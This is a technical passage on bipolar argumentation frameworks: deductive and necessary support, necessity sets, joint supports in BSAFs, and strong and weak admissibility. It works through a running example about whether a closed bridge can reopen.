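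In the court example, K(a) is {a, x} and K(b) is {b, c}. Because x and c attack each other, the two coalitions do too, which shows the conflict between the courts directly. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex proved that K(a) attacks K(b) exactly when a attacks b after all the passes in step 3. Treating each coalition as a single node gives matching admissible sets and stable extensions, so a modeller can use either method. When supports form a cycle, all the arguments on it have the same coalition and are accepted or rejected together.

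The coalition K(a) contains what someone takes on by accepting the argument a. Accepting a while rejecting a member of K(a) would make no sense, so an accepted set should contain everything that its members deductively support. This requirement is called *closure*. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex proved that the largest conflict-free sets after all the passes are exactly the largest sets that are closed and contain no direct attack.

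Every complete extension is also closed. If a is in and deductively supports b, then step 3 makes every attacker of b an attacker of a as well. Since a is in, all of its attackers are out. All of b's attackers are therefore out, so b is in. For necessary support, the same reasoning shows that a complete extension contains every necessary supporter of its members.

Smaller admissible sets can fail to be closed under support. For example, if a supports b and there are no attacks, {a} is admissible even though it omits b. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) therefore adds closure as a condition for admissible sets under deductive support.

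Closure is also possible without adding attacks. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) achieves it for arguments built from rules, some of which are strict, meaning that their conclusions follow deductively. Each support link runs from a set of arguments to the argument that a strict rule builds from them. The semantics uses these links only to pass non-acceptance back from the supported argument to the set. Because each link starts from a set, rejecting the supported argument shows only that its supporters cannot all be accepted, whereas a mediated attack has to target a particular one.

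Adding indirect attacks can make an argument attack itself, even if nobody drew such an attack. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex list the cases for deductive support. Apart from a direct attack by a on itself, they are:

- a supports b, and b attacks a;
- a supports b, and a attacks b;
- a supports both b and c, and c attacks b.

In every case there is a direct attack inside K(a). For necessary support, the corresponding set contains a and everything it needs. Suppose a plan to repaint a bridge needs the deck to be closed to traffic, but also needs the painters' bus to run across it. The two requirements attack each other, so the plan attacks itself. Either requirement could be accepted without the other, but the plan cannot be accepted in any extension. Such a self-attack is useful to a modeller because it means that either the claim is impossible or one of the links is wrong.

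### Which principles separate the methods

Yu and van der Torre tested how well each kind of indirect attack ensures properties such as closure. They compared seven ways of treating support. Four add a single kind of indirect attack, one adds supported and super-mediated attacks for the deductive reading, one adds secondary and inherited attacks for the necessary reading, and the last uses evidential support. Combining each with Dung's complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics gives 28 semantics, which they checked against fourteen principles.

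Several principles only restate how a method works. For example, one requires that drawing a supported attack explicitly should change nothing, which is what one would expect of a method that adds supported attacks anyway. The others are more informative:

| Principle | Requirement | Does it separate the methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | an accepted argument brings in whatever it supports | yes: mediated attacks secure it, secondary attacks do not |
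| Inverse closure | an accepted argument brings in whatever supports it | yes: secondary attacks secure it, mediated attacks do not |
| Directionality | a part of the graph that nothing outside attacks or supports can be evaluated alone | yes: it holds for supported and secondary attacks, but not for mediated or inherited ones |
| Global support | every accepted argument has an accepted supporter | yes: only the evidential method requires it |
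| Conflict-freeness | no accepted argument directly attacks another | no: it always holds |
| Addition persistence | a new support link between two accepted arguments leaves the extension standing | no: it always holds |
| Number of extensions | new support links never increase the number of extensions | no: it holds only for grounded semantics, where there is always exactly one |

Dung's stable semantics violates directionality even without support. For the other three semantics, directionality affects whether someone can evaluate a tree of claims from the bottom up. Secondary attacks run from a subclaim up to the claims that need it, so the lower part of the tree can be settled first, but mediated attacks run back down. If the links from E1 and E2 to S3 are deductive, an objection to S3 also attacks both the cameras and the weigh station, and anyone who had already settled E1 and E2 would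 have to revisit them.

Adding a support link can increase the number of preferred extensions, as Yu and van der Torre's counterexample shows. In it, b attacks a and a attacks c. Nothing attacks b, and b defends c against a, so the only preferred extension is {b, c}. If c is also necessary for b, the attack on c creates a secondary attack on b. Then a and b attack each other, and there are two preferred extensions, {a} and {b, c}. Because a support link can create a cycle of attacks in this way, a modeller has to check for cycles after adding the indirect attacks.

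Unlike the deductive and necessary methods, the evidential method does not treat support as transitive. Suppose that a is prima facie and supports b, b supports c, and an accepted argument d attacks b. Then c loses its only backing, but adding a direct support link from a to c restores it. Under the deductive and necessary methods, adding that link changes nothing, because indirect attacks already follow chains of links.

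Some published results need correcting. Yu and van der Torre claim closure for supported attacks alone, but this fails in a graph with four arguments where a supports c, c attacks b, and an unattacked argument d attacks c. The only indirect attack is from a to b, so a is in while c, which it supports, is out. Removing the support link would bring b in, which also conflicts with their claim that supported attacks pass a test on removing support. The mirror-image claim, inverse closure for inherited attacks alone, fails for the same reason. Their treatment of necessary support stops after one pass, so it does not guarantee inverse closure either, as the two courts show. Their results also list the full deductive method as satisfying the principle for secondary attacks and the full necessary method as satisfying the one for mediated attacks. These two entries seem to be swapped.

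In *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics*, Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the same seven methods using the labels in, out and undecided. They ask when a complete labelling survives the addition or removal of a link. If a modeller adds only secondary attacks, a new support link from an argument labelled in never changes the labels, because that argument's attackers are all out and the attacks they pass on have no effect.

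Removing a link between two accepted arguments also does not change the labels under any of the six methods that add attacks. It can change them under the evidential method, because the supported argument may lose its only backing. In the bridge example, C would stay in under the six methods if the link from S1 to C were deleted or accidentally left out. These methods can take account of an objection to a requirement, but they cannot detect that a requirement is missing.

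### The bridge under pairwise links

None of the three attackers in the bridge example supports anything or has a supporter, so the indirect attacks are easy to list.

If every link is necessary, X attacks C through S2. Z attacks S3 through E1, and then C through S3. Nothing attacks Z, so the argument about the broken cameras defeats S3 and C, even though the weigh station could enforce the weight limit.

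If every support link is deductive, there are no indirect attacks. A mediated attack would need an argument that supports S2, X or E1, and there is no such argument. The labels are therefore the same as they would be without the supports, and C wrongly remains accepted when S2 is defeated.

The mixed reading, with necessary links into C and deductive links into S3, does better. Once the modeller has reversed the necessary links, the only indirect attack is a mediated one from X to C. When Y is present, X is out and C is in, which is correct. When Y is withdrawn, X is in, so S2 and C are both out, which is also correct.

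It still fails when the weigh station closes while the cameras are broken. Let W, the claim that the weigh station has closed, attack E2. Neither Z nor W indirectly attacks S3, so S3 and C both stay in.

| Links | All nine claims | Y withdrawn | W added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct labels* | S3 in, C in | S3 in, C out | S3 out, C out |
| All necessary | S3 out, C out | S3 out, C out | S3 out, C out |
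| All deductive | S3 in, C in | S3 in, C in | S3 in, C in |
| Mixed | S3 in, C in | S3 in, C out | S3 in, C in |

No other choice of necessary and deductive links would help. If the link from E1 to S3 is necessary, whether or not it is also deductive, the broken cameras alone are enough to defeat S3. Likewise, if the link from E2 is necessary, the closed weigh station alone is enough. If neither link is necessary, S3 stays in even when E1 and E2 are both defeated.

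Drawing the attacks on S3 by hand would not help either, with only these ten claims in the graph. S3 would need an attacker that is in when both means of enforcement fail and out when either one works. Z is in whenever the cameras are broken, even if the weigh station is open, and W is in whenever the weigh station is closed, even if the cameras work. None of the other claims depends on both means failing.

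Pairwise necessary and deductive links therefore cannot express "at least one of these". Pairwise evidential links give the right result for S3 but not for C. To give the right result for both claims, the graph has to record that E1 and E2 form one group of alternatives, and a link that starts from a single argument cannot record that.

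## Evaluating claims that need all, or any, of their supporters

An argumentation framework with necessities (AFN) can represent a group of arguments as a necessity set when another argument needs at least one of them. Nouioua and Boutouhami define an AFN as a triple ⟨A, R, N⟩, where A is a set of arguments, R is the attack relation, and N links each necessity set to the argument that depends on it.

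Each supporter that an argument requires goes in its own necessity set, and supporters that are alternatives to each other share a set. The argument therefore needs at least one supporter from every set, which makes its necessity sets an AND of ORs. In the bridge example, C has the sets {S1}, {S2} and {S3}, so it needs all three. S3 has the single set {E1, E2}, so it needs at least one of E1 and E2. The other seven claims have no necessity sets.

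Omitting a necessity set from a model makes a claim too easy to accept, while omitting an alternative makes it too hard. Anyone who wants the bridge open has a reason to point out a forgotten weigh station, but may have no reason to point out a forgotten safety requirement. It therefore makes sense to check a model for missing sets first.

Some alternatives have several parts. Suppose the cameras can enforce the weight limit only if staff are available to read the images (E3). S3 then needs either E2 or both E1 and E3. Written as an AND of ORs, this gives two necessity sets, {E1, E2} and {E3, E2}. Adding a node for the whole camera scheme is usually clearer. That node has the necessity sets {E1} and {E3}, and S3 needs either it or E2.

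### Labelling the bridge from the bottom up

Nouioua and Boutouhami extend the three labels to necessity sets. An argument is:

- *in* when all its attackers are out and each of its necessity sets has at least one member in;
- *out* when at least one attacker is in, or when all the members of one of its necessity sets are out;
- *undecided* when neither condition holds.

Without necessity sets, these are the rules for Dung's framework.

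If a finite graph has no cycles of attacks, necessity links or a mix of the two, one pass is enough to label it. Arguments with no attackers and no necessity sets are in. Each remaining argument gets its label once all its attackers and supporters have theirs. It is in if every necessity set has at least one member that is in and every attacker is out. Otherwise it is out. No argument is left undecided, so the grounded, preferred and stable semantics all give the same result.

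The table applies this to the bridge. In the last column, W is the claim that the weigh station has closed, which attacks E2.

| Step | Node | Attackers | Necessity sets | All nine claims | Y withdrawn | W added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | none | none | in | in | in |
| 1 | Y | none | none | in | absent | in |
| 1 | Z | none | none | in | in | in |
| 1 | W | none | none | absent | absent | in |
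| 2 | X | Y | none | out | in | out |
| 2 | E1 | Z | none | out | out | out |
| 2 | E2 | W, if present | none | in | in | out |
| 3 | S2 | X | none | in | out | in |
| 3 | S3 | none | {E1, E2} | in | in | out |
| 4 | C | none | {S1}, {S2}, {S3} | in | out | out |

All three verdicts on C are correct. With all nine claims present, E2 is enough to support S3 even though the cameras are broken. When Y is withdrawn, S2, the only member of its set, is out, so C is out. When the weigh station closes, both members of {E1, E2} are out, which defeats S3 and then C. No choice of pairwise necessary and deductive links gave the right verdict in all three cases.

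Nouioua and Boutouhami show that computing Dung's extensions without the necessity sets, then discarding any that violate a requirement, does not always give the AFN's extensions. In their example, a attacks b, and b is necessary for c. The AFN has one stable extension, {a}. Dung's rules give only {a, c}, which contains c without b, so discarding it leaves no extension. The same happens in the bridge example when Y is withdrawn. Dung's only extension contains C without S2, and discarding it also loses the correct verdicts on the steel and the weigh station.

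### Undecided subclaims

The three labelling rules amount to one calculation if we order the labels from out, the lowest, through undecided to in, the highest:

- Each necessity set has the value of its highest-labelled member.
- Each attacker contributes the opposite of its own label, so an attacker that is out contributes in, and an undecided one contributes undecided.
- The argument's label is the lowest of these values, or in if there are none.

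Suppose the surveyors insist that their marker was sound, so that X and Y attack each other. Under grounded semantics, X, Y and S2 are undecided, so the set {S2} and C are undecided too. If the weigh station also closes, S3 fails and C is out, however the dispute about the piers is resolved. A conjunction is therefore out once one requirement fails, even if others are undecided, and a disjunction is likewise accepted once one alternative is accepted.

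Grounded semantics can be too cautious when the alternatives conflict. Suppose someone repairs the cameras, so Z no longer applies, but the budget covers only one means of enforcement. E1 and E2 now attack each other, and the grounded labelling leaves E1, E2, S3 and C undecided. But there are two preferred extensions, one with the cameras and one with the weigh station, and both contain S3 and C, so the bridge can reopen either way. A reasoner should therefore check whether a claim that rests on competing alternatives belongs to every preferred extension, and not rely on the grounded label alone.

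A necessity link can also complete a cycle that the attacks alone do not contain. Another of Nouioua and Boutouhami's examples has this structure:

- a: the concert's light show goes ahead;
- b: the generator keeps running;
- c: the mains supply is on;
- d: the power company has cut the mains supply.

The light show (a) needs the generator (b) or the mains (c), so a has the necessity set {b, c}. The light show would also overload the generator, so a attacks b. The mains are off (d), so d attacks c. Then d is in and c is out, and the light show needs the generator that it would overload, so a and b are undecided. The graph therefore has no stable extension, even though its attacks form no cycle. Dung's guarantee for graphs without attack cycles carries over only to graphs in which attacks and necessity links together form no cycle.

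### At least k of n

Suppose C also requires approval from at least two of three inspectors, P1, P2 and P3. Three more necessity sets, {P1, P2}, {P1, P3} and {P2, P3}, express this. If only P1 is accepted, {P2, P3} has no accepted member. If any two are accepted, each of these three sets contains at least one of them.

In general, to require at least k of n supporters, a modeller writes down every set of n − k + 1 of them. If at least k supporters are in, at most n − k are not, so every set contains at least one that is in. If fewer than k are in, at least n − k + 1 are not, so at least one set contains none that are in. The number of sets is the binomial coefficient C(n, k − 1), the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from n.

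| Requirement | Members in each set | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| any 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| all 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| at least 2 of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| at least 3 of 5 | 3 | 10 |
| at least 6 of 10 | 5 | 252 |
| at least 11 of 20 | 10 | 184,756 |

All of these sets are needed. If a modeller drops one, the k − 1 supporters outside it include at least one member of every other set, so the claim can be accepted with one supporter too few.

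Intermediate claims avoid the growth. Number the supporters a₁ to aₙ, and let T(i, j) be the claim that at least j of the first i hold. When j is at least 2 and i is greater than j, T(i, j) has two necessity sets:

- {T(i − 1, j), aᵢ}, because either the earlier supporters already include j that hold, or aᵢ has to supply the last one;
- {T(i − 1, j − 1)}, because at least j − 1 of the earlier supporters must hold in either case.

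When i equals j, the first set is just {aᵢ}, since i − 1 supporters cannot include i that hold. When j is 1, only the first set applies. The construction uses k(n − k + 1) intermediate claims. For 11 of 20, 110 claims with at most two small sets each replace 184,756 sets. For 3 of 5, nine claims replace ten sets, so the direct list is easier to read.

Counting supporters treats them as equal and separate. If two inspectors used the same gauge, one objection to the gauge should count against both. The graph captures this only if it includes the gauge's accuracy as a necessity for each inspector's claim.

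Necessity sets can impose a minimum number of accepted supporters but not a maximum, because accepting another member of a set never makes that set harder to satisfy. Requiring exactly two supporters would take added attacks or an explicit acceptance formula.

### Coherent sets and defence

In a graph with cycles, the labelling rules may allow several labellings, and some of them accept claims that have no basis. Nouioua and Boutouhami therefore replace conflict-freeness, the minimum condition in Dung's framework, with a stronger one. It has four parts:

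- A set is *closed* under necessities if, for each of its members, it contains at least one argument from each of that member's necessity sets.
- An argument is *powerful* in a set if some sequence of the set's members ends with that argument and satisfies two conditions. The first argument in the sequence has no necessity sets. Each later argument has, in each of its necessity sets, at least one argument that came earlier.
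- A set is *coherent* if all its members are powerful in it. Equivalently, it is closed and none of its members depends on a cycle of necessities.
- A set is *strongly coherent* if it is coherent and conflict-free.

For C, one suitable sequence is S1, S2, E2, S3, C. The arguments before each one meet its support requirements. The set {C, S1, S3, E2} is not closed because it lacks S2.

There are two smallest coherent sets that contain C. Both contain S1, S2 and S3, but one relies on E1 and the other on E2. They represent the two ways to make the case for reopening the bridge. Z attacks only the case that relies on cameras, and W attacks only the case that relies on the weigh station, so neither defeats C alone, but together they do. X attacks S2, which both cases rely on.

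A set E defends an argument a if adding a to E gives a coherent set and E attacks every coherent set that contains an attacker of a. E can therefore answer an attacker by attacking it directly or by attacking something in each possible case for it, and needs no answer to an attacker that belongs to no coherent set.

Admissible sets and complete, grounded and preferred extensions are defined as in Dung's framework, except that strong coherence replaces conflict-freeness and the new form of defence replaces the old. A stable extension is a strongly coherent set that *deactivates* every argument outside it, meaning that the extension attacks every coherent set containing that argument. Nouioua and Boutouhami prove that, as in Dung's framework, every stable extension is preferred and every preferred extension is complete.

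For the bridge with all nine claims, the first round of the grounded calculation gives F(∅) = {S1, E2, Y, Z}. The second round adds S2 and S3, and the third adds C. C can enter only once all three of its requirements are in the set, a restriction that Dung's rules don't impose.

Polberg (2016), in *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework*, gives an example in which defence depends on blocking every alternative. An airport timetable fits its main part:

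- a: the flight leaves at nine;
- b: runway 1 is free at nine;
- c: runway 2 is free at nine;
- d: runway 1 is flooded;
- e: a crew will be repairing runway 2 at nine.

The flight needs one of the runways, so a has the necessity set {b, c}. The flood attacks b, and the repairs attack c. The airport does not allow repairs during a departure, so a attacks e.

The repair claim cannot defend itself alone, because it attacks only the case that uses runway 2, and the flight could still leave from runway 1. Adding d rules out runway 1 as well, so {d, e} is admissible. The preferred extensions are {d, e} and {a, c, d}, and both are stable. In {a, c, d}, the flight leaves from runway 2 and the repairs do not go ahead. The grounded extension is {d}, because only the flood does not depend on how the conflict over runway 2 is resolved.

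Polberg also includes an argument f that attacks d and is necessary for itself. In the airport version, f could be a denial of the flood based only on itself. No coherent set contains f, so d is in even though nothing attacks f.

### Claims that need each other

The same treatment applies when two claims each need the other. Suppose an archive holds a diary and a letter that may be by the same author. The only way to authenticate either is to compare its handwriting with the other's. Let a be the claim that the diary is genuine and b the claim that the letter is genuine, so a has the necessity set {b} and b has {a}. The letter is dated from Rome, so b attacks c, the claim that the author never visited Rome. Nouioua and Boutouhami use a graph of this form.

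The three labelling rules do not settle the status of a and b, which can be both in, both out or both undecided. If both are in, each has its requirement met, and if both are out, each lacks its only supporter.

A powerful sequence must start with an argument that has no necessity sets, but both a and b have necessity sets. Neither can therefore belong to a coherent set, so both are out. The attack on c then has no effect, and the only complete extension is {c}.

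*Handling Preferences in Argumentation Frameworks with Necessities* (Boudhar, Nouioua and Risch) uses the earlier pairwise version of the framework, which bans question-begging cycles by requiring the necessity relation to be transitive and irreflexive. If a needs b and b needs a, transitivity implies that a needs itself, which irreflexivity forbids. The set version lets a modeller draw the cycle and handles it during evaluation. This makes it more useful for transcribing real discussions, which can contain circular arguments.

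An *out* label here means only that the case for the documents lacks support, not that they are forgeries. The claim that the author never visited Rome is *in* by default, because it has no necessity sets and no effective attacker. If that claim should also need evidence, the modeller has to give it a necessity set.

A cycle in the graph is harmless if one of its claims can get the support it needs from outside the cycle. Suppose the archive finds a verified sample of the author's handwriting, and let d be the claim that the sample is authentic. The letter can now be compared with either the diary or the sample, so the necessity set of b becomes {a, d}. The claims can be accepted in the order d, b, a, because d needs no support, d supports b, and b supports a, although a and b still support each other.

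Now suppose the archive discovers that the author's secretary wrote the sample. This new claim, r, attacks d. Every coherent set that contains a or b also contains d, so r deactivates both, and they should be out again.

The labelling version does not guarantee this result. To exclude circular cases, Nouioua and Boutouhami require a labelling to be *safe*: the arguments labelled in must form a coherent set, and every argument that is not powerful in the full set A must be out. In this graph, a and b are powerful in A because A contains d, even though d is out. The labelling that leaves a and b undecided is therefore safe and obeys all the labelling rules. This contradicts the theorem that the arguments labelled out in a complete labelling are exactly those that the corresponding extension deactivates.

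The extension-based definitions give the right answer, and a small change makes the labels agree with them. The modeller looks for a powerful sequence among the arguments that are not out, rather than in A. Once d is out, a and b have no such sequence, so they are out too. When labelling a cyclic graph by hand, the modeller should repeat this check whenever another argument goes out.

### A shorter rule for support cycles

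Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, give a simpler treatment for links between single arguments. With necessary support, a set S defeats an argument if any of these conditions holds:

- a member of S attacks it;
- it needs an argument that S defeats;
- a chain of support links leads from it back to itself.

An argument is acceptable with respect to S if S defeats all its attackers and everything it needs is acceptable. The first two conditions for defeat already applied to graphs without support cycles. The third is new and does not depend on S, so a modeller can start by rejecting every argument on a support cycle, along with everything that needs such an argument, and then evaluate the rest as an acyclic support graph.

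In their example, a and b need each other, and c needs b. Argument c attacks d, d attacks e, and f needs e. The cycle of support between a and b rules both out, and c is out because it needs b. This leaves d with no effective attacker, so d is in, e is out, and f is out because it needs e. The only complete extension is {d}.

Alfano and colleagues state that their semantics is equivalent to Nouioua and Boutouhami's when every necessity set has a single member. In that case, being on a support cycle is enough to rule an argument out, because the argument has no alternative supporter. Their semantics cannot simply be extended to larger sets, which can include one. The diary and the letter were on a support cycle, but the handwriting sample gave the letter another way to meet its requirement.

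They justify the rule with a principle from logic programming, where nothing can be true solely because of itself. For example, the rule "a if a" gives no reason to believe a, and a is false in its smallest model. They add that one semantics for frameworks with acceptance formulas rejects circular pairs for the same reason.

Their frameworks can also include attacks on support links. A cycle then counts only if all its links belong to the set under evaluation. If an accepted argument defeats one of the links, for example by showing that the letter can be authenticated without the diary, the claims on the cycle no longer fail automatically.

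Alfano and colleagues extend the semantics to deductive support in ordinary bipolar frameworks by reversing the support arrows. A cycle of deductive supports therefore also defeats all its members and anything that deductively supports them. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex's method, by contrast, accepts two arguments that deductively support each other if nothing attacks them.

The stricter rule seems wrong for deductive support. "The parcel weighs one kilogram" and "the parcel weighs 1,000 grams" imply each other, so they deductively support each other. Under the 2024 semantics, both are out even if nobody disputes the weight. "The parcel weighs one kilogram and is insured" is also out, because it implies the claim about the weight. The equivalence of two statements doesn't prove either of them, but it is no reason to reject them.

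Some necessary links raise the same problem. Alfano and colleagues discuss a menu like Yu and van der Torre's, with meat in place of beef. White wine requires fish, and they add a second link so that fish also requires white wine. All the preferred extensions then contain meat and red wine, although a menu with fish and white wine would meet both requirements. The links here represent which items must appear together, not evidence for those items, so there is no circular argument to reject.

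A modeller should therefore ask what the cycle represents. If each claim is supposed to justify the other, as with the diary and the letter, both should fail unless something outside the cycle supports them. If the claims are equivalent or have to go together, merging them into one node is better. On the menu, a single node for "fish with white wine" would attack both meat and red wine, and both would attack it. The framework would then have two preferred extensions, one for each menu.

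## Handling an attack on the claim when its subclaims stand

Every objection in the bridge example so far attacks a subclaim or something below one. Suppose a load test found the bridge unsafe. This argument, L, attacks C directly, and nobody has refuted S1, S2 or S3.

If C has the necessity sets {S1}, {S2} and {S3}, then L is in, C is out and the three subclaims stay in. This may or may not be right, because the necessity sets show only that C needs all three subclaims, and the three may not be enough for C. To find out, the modeller can apply the test for deductive links to the whole group by asking whether, if C is refuted, at least one of S1, S2 and S3 must be rejected.

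Read literally, the three subclaims do not entail C. The steel can pass inspection, the piers can stay where they are and the weight limit can be enforceable while the deck rots. The subclaims only make C plausible, so C can be rejected while all three are accepted. But if design calculations show that any bridge of this type that meets the three conditions will carry traffic safely, then the subclaims entail C, and nobody can consistently accept all three and L as well.

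The modeller should also check that L attacks the same C that the subclaims entail. If regulations define a bridge as fit to reopen whenever it meets the three conditions, the subclaims entail that the bridge may legally reopen. A bad load test would then be a reason to change the regulations rather than an objection to that claim.

### Joint deductive support

Pairwise support links cannot express that S1, S2 and S3 jointly entail C. If each subclaim deductively supports C, each is treated as sufficient for C, so the load test L makes a mediated attack on all three. The attack also reaches the weigh station through S3. One load test would therefore be treated as refuting the steel inspection, the position of the piers, the weight limit and the means of enforcing it, although it shows only that the three subclaims are not all true.

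| Support for C | Labels once L attacks C |
|---|---|
| Three necessary links | S1, S2 and S3 in, C out |
| Three deductive links | S1, S2, S3 and C all out |
| One deductive link from the set {S1, S2, S3} | C out, and at least one of S1, S2 and S3 not accepted |

The last row needs a link that starts from a set. Berthold, Rapberger and Ulbricht (2024), in *Capturing Non-flat Assumption-based Argumentation with Bipolar SETAFs*, defined a framework with such links. They wanted to represent assumption-based argumentation, in which reasoners apply rules to assumptions. In its "non-flat" form the rules can derive further assumptions, which Dung's framework cannot capture. A *bipolar set-argumentation framework* (BSAF) is a triple ⟨A, R_att, R_sup⟩ like a BAF, except that every attack and every support runs from a set of arguments to a single argument. The support is deductive, and the definitions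 build closure into admissibility:

- The *closure* of a set E contains E, every argument that a subset of E supports, every argument that a subset of this larger set supports, and so on until nothing new appears. E is *closed* if it equals its closure.
- E *defends* an argument if E attacks every closed set that attacks it.
- E is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and closed and defends all its members.

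Complete, grounded and preferred extensions then follow as in Dung's framework, except that a BSAF can have several grounded extensions or none.

Only closed attackers count, so a set can answer an attack by refuting something the attacker commits its proponents to. Suppose that L commits the testers to having driven their lorries over this bridge, and that the drivers' records show the lorries were on the next bridge downstream. The records attack the closure of {L}, though not the test result itself, and that is enough to defend C.

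Without the drivers' records, nothing attacks L, so no set can defend C. An admissible set therefore leaves out C and, because it must be closed, at least one of S1, S2 and S3. Any choice of subclaims that omits at least one is admissible, with or without L, which makes fourteen admissible sets. The largest are {L, S1, S2}, {L, S1, S3} and {L, S2, S3}, each of which gives up one subclaim. In the full graph, S3 is harder to give up than S1 or S2, because the weigh station (E2) deductively supports the weight limit (S3) and has to be dropped with it.

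A supported argument can also be unacceptable even when none of its attackers is accepted. In *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports*, Berthold, Blümel and colleagues (2026) give an example of a BSAF in which a and b jointly support c. Argument f attacks c, and only d and e together can defeat f, but c attacks d. Accepting c therefore rules out an argument that c needs for its defence. Since accepting both a and b would require accepting c, they cannot both be accepted, even though no admissible set contains f.

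### When no complete extension exists

The BSAF for the bridge is defective because it has no complete extension, and therefore no grounded one. Nothing attacks S1, S2, S3 or L, so every set defends them and a complete extension would have to contain all four. Closure would then add C, which L attacks. Berthold and colleagues found the same problem in a small graph of their own and trace it to closure and defence, which can impose incompatible requirements. They tried two repairs.

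The first weakens closure, so that a set must contain an argument it supports only if it can also defend that argument. This version, marked with the letter gamma, guarantees at least one admissible set in every BSAF. For the bridge, though, it makes {L, S1, S2, S3} admissible, since the set cannot defend C and so need not contain it. This gives up the entailment that the joint link was meant to express. Berthold and colleagues object to this kind of result, in which a reasoner accepts jointly sufficient grounds without their conclusion.

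The second repair by Berthold and colleagues, marked delta, makes the definition of defence stricter. A set E defends an argument only if it also defends everything in the closure of E with that argument added. So {L, S1, S2} no longer defends S3, because adding S3 would bring in C, which the set does not defend. The three preferred extensions become complete, and Berthold and colleagues prove that a complete extension under this definition exists whenever an admissible set does. Each of the three is also a minimal complete extension, so the graph has three grounded extensions and no single cautious answer.

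The delta version also helps when a BSAF records that C needs its subclaims, which it does through deductive links from C back to S1, S2 and S3. If L is removed again and Y is withdrawn, the survey defeats S2. C has no attacker, so every set defends it under the original definition. But accepting C would require accepting S2, so the original semantics again has no complete extension. The delta version has one, {S1, S3, E2, X, Z}, which rightly omits C. A BSAF still cannot record that S3 needs E1 or E2, because the reversed link would have to run from S3 to "at least one of these", and every link in a BSAF ends at a single argument.

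### Strong and weak admissibility

Critics have found ordinary admissibility both too lenient and too strict, even in frameworks without supports. It is too lenient because an argument can defend itself, so if a and b attack each other, {a} is admissible. It is too strict because an argument that nobody could accept, such as one that attacks itself, can still block others. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger, 2025) extends the usual remedies to BSAFs: *strong* admissibility, which rules out self-defence, and *weak* admissibility, which lets a set ignore attackers that could never be accepted.

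In a strongly admissible set, each member must be defended by other members that are themselves defended in the same way, so every defence starts from unattacked arguments. The whole set must also be closed, but the smaller sets used in these defences need not be. If a attacks b, b attacks c, and a also supports c, then {a} isn't closed, but it can still defend c, so {a, c} is strongly admissible. If the smaller sets had to be closed too, a's support for c would prevent {a} from defending c.

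In Dung's framework the largest strongly admissible set is the grounded extension. With joint support the two can differ, and the bridge example shows why that matters. Suppose someone claims that the test rig was miscalibrated (M) and the testers deny it, so L and M attack each other. Nothing else bears on the dispute. A complete extension must contain S1, S2 and S3, because nothing attacks them. By closure it must also contain C, and it needs M to defend C against L. The only complete extension is therefore {M, S1, S2, S3, C}, which is also the grounded extension.

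The grounded semantics, normally the most cautious, accepts that the rig was miscalibrated. The three undisputed subclaims entail C, so they are arguably evidence against L, but they are not evidence about the rig. Strong admissibility avoids this mistake because M has no defender except itself. The largest strongly admissible sets are {S1, S2}, {S1, S3} and {S2, S3}.

| Sets accepted for the bridge | L undisputed | L and M attack each other |
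|---|---|---|
| Preferred | {L, S1, S2}, {L, S1, S3}, {L, S2, S3} | the same three, and {M, S1, S2, S3, C} |
| Grounded | none | {M, S1, S2, S3, C} |
| Grounded, delta version | {L, S1, S2}, {L, S1, S3}, {L, S2, S3} | {S1, S2}, {S1, S3}, {S2, S3} |
| Largest strongly admissible | {L, S1, S2}, {L, S1, S3}, {L, S2, S3} | {S1, S2}, {S1, S3}, {S2, S3} |
| Largest strongly admissible, gamma version | {L, S1, S2, S3} | {S1, S2, S3} |

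When M disputes the load test, a strongly admissible set still has to leave out a subclaim, although nobody has established that the bridge is unsafe. Berthold and colleagues prove that every strongly admissible set is contained in every complete extension, but also that with supports there may be no unique largest strongly admissible set. The gamma version of closure restores it, again by letting S1, S2 and S3 stand without C. For a modeller who wants the entailment respected, the preferred extensions seem the best place to start, since they list every available position. Strong admissibility can then show which parts of each position depend only on undisputed arguments.

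Weak admissibility would matter if the load test undermined itself. Suppose the test report includes a note that no reading taken that day is valid, so L attacks itself as well as C. Nothing else attacks L, so no ordinary admissible set contains C. A weakly admissible set can contain C without attacking L, because L belongs to no weakly admissible set of the arguments that remain after removing the set and everything it attacks. The set {S1, S2, S3, C} is therefore weakly admissible.

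In an attack-only framework, deleting every self-attacking argument leaves the weakly admissible positions unchanged. This no longer holds when the framework includes supports. If C were self-contradictory, S1, S2 and S3 would together imply a contradiction. Closure prevents all three from being accepted while C is in the graph, but they could all be accepted if the modeller deleted C. Berthold and colleagues could not repair weak admissibility with the gamma version, because results for separate parts of a graph then no longer combine into a result for the whole.

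### Rejecting the weakest subclaim

Three preferred extensions are appropriate if the engineers are equally confident in all three subclaims. If they trust the steel inspection and the weight limit more than their knowledge of the piers, they will want to give up S2. In *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, Cramer and Friese use preferences to make such choices. They add a ranking of all the arguments by strength, with ties allowed, to the joint supports.

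The ranking affects the labels only when one member of a supporting set has to go. An argument is legally *out* in either of two cases:

- an accepted argument attacks it;
- it belongs to a set that supports a rejected argument, all the other members of that set are in, and none of them is weaker.

In the second case, the rejection has to trace back through a finite chain of supports to an argument with an accepted attacker. Without this condition, every argument in an endless chain of supports could be rejected even though nothing attacks any of them.

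An argument is legally *in* if all its attackers are out and it meets a further condition for every supporting set in which it is the weakest member or tied for weakest. If the argument that the set supports is in, the condition is met. If the supported argument is undecided, at least one other member of the set must be out or undecided. If the supported argument is out, at least one other member must be out or at least two others must be undecided. An admissible labelling labels an argument in only if it is legally in, and out if and only if it is legally out. An admissible labelling is preferred if no other admissible labelling has all the same arguments in and more.

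For the bridge, L is in and C is out. If S1, S2 and S3 are equally strong, there are three preferred labellings, each with one of them out. If S2 is weaker than S1 and S3, then in the intended labelling S2 is out and S1 and S3 are in. Cramer and Friese give an example with three supporters, one of which is a logical consequence of the axioms. That supporter is always in, so there are only two preferred labellings.

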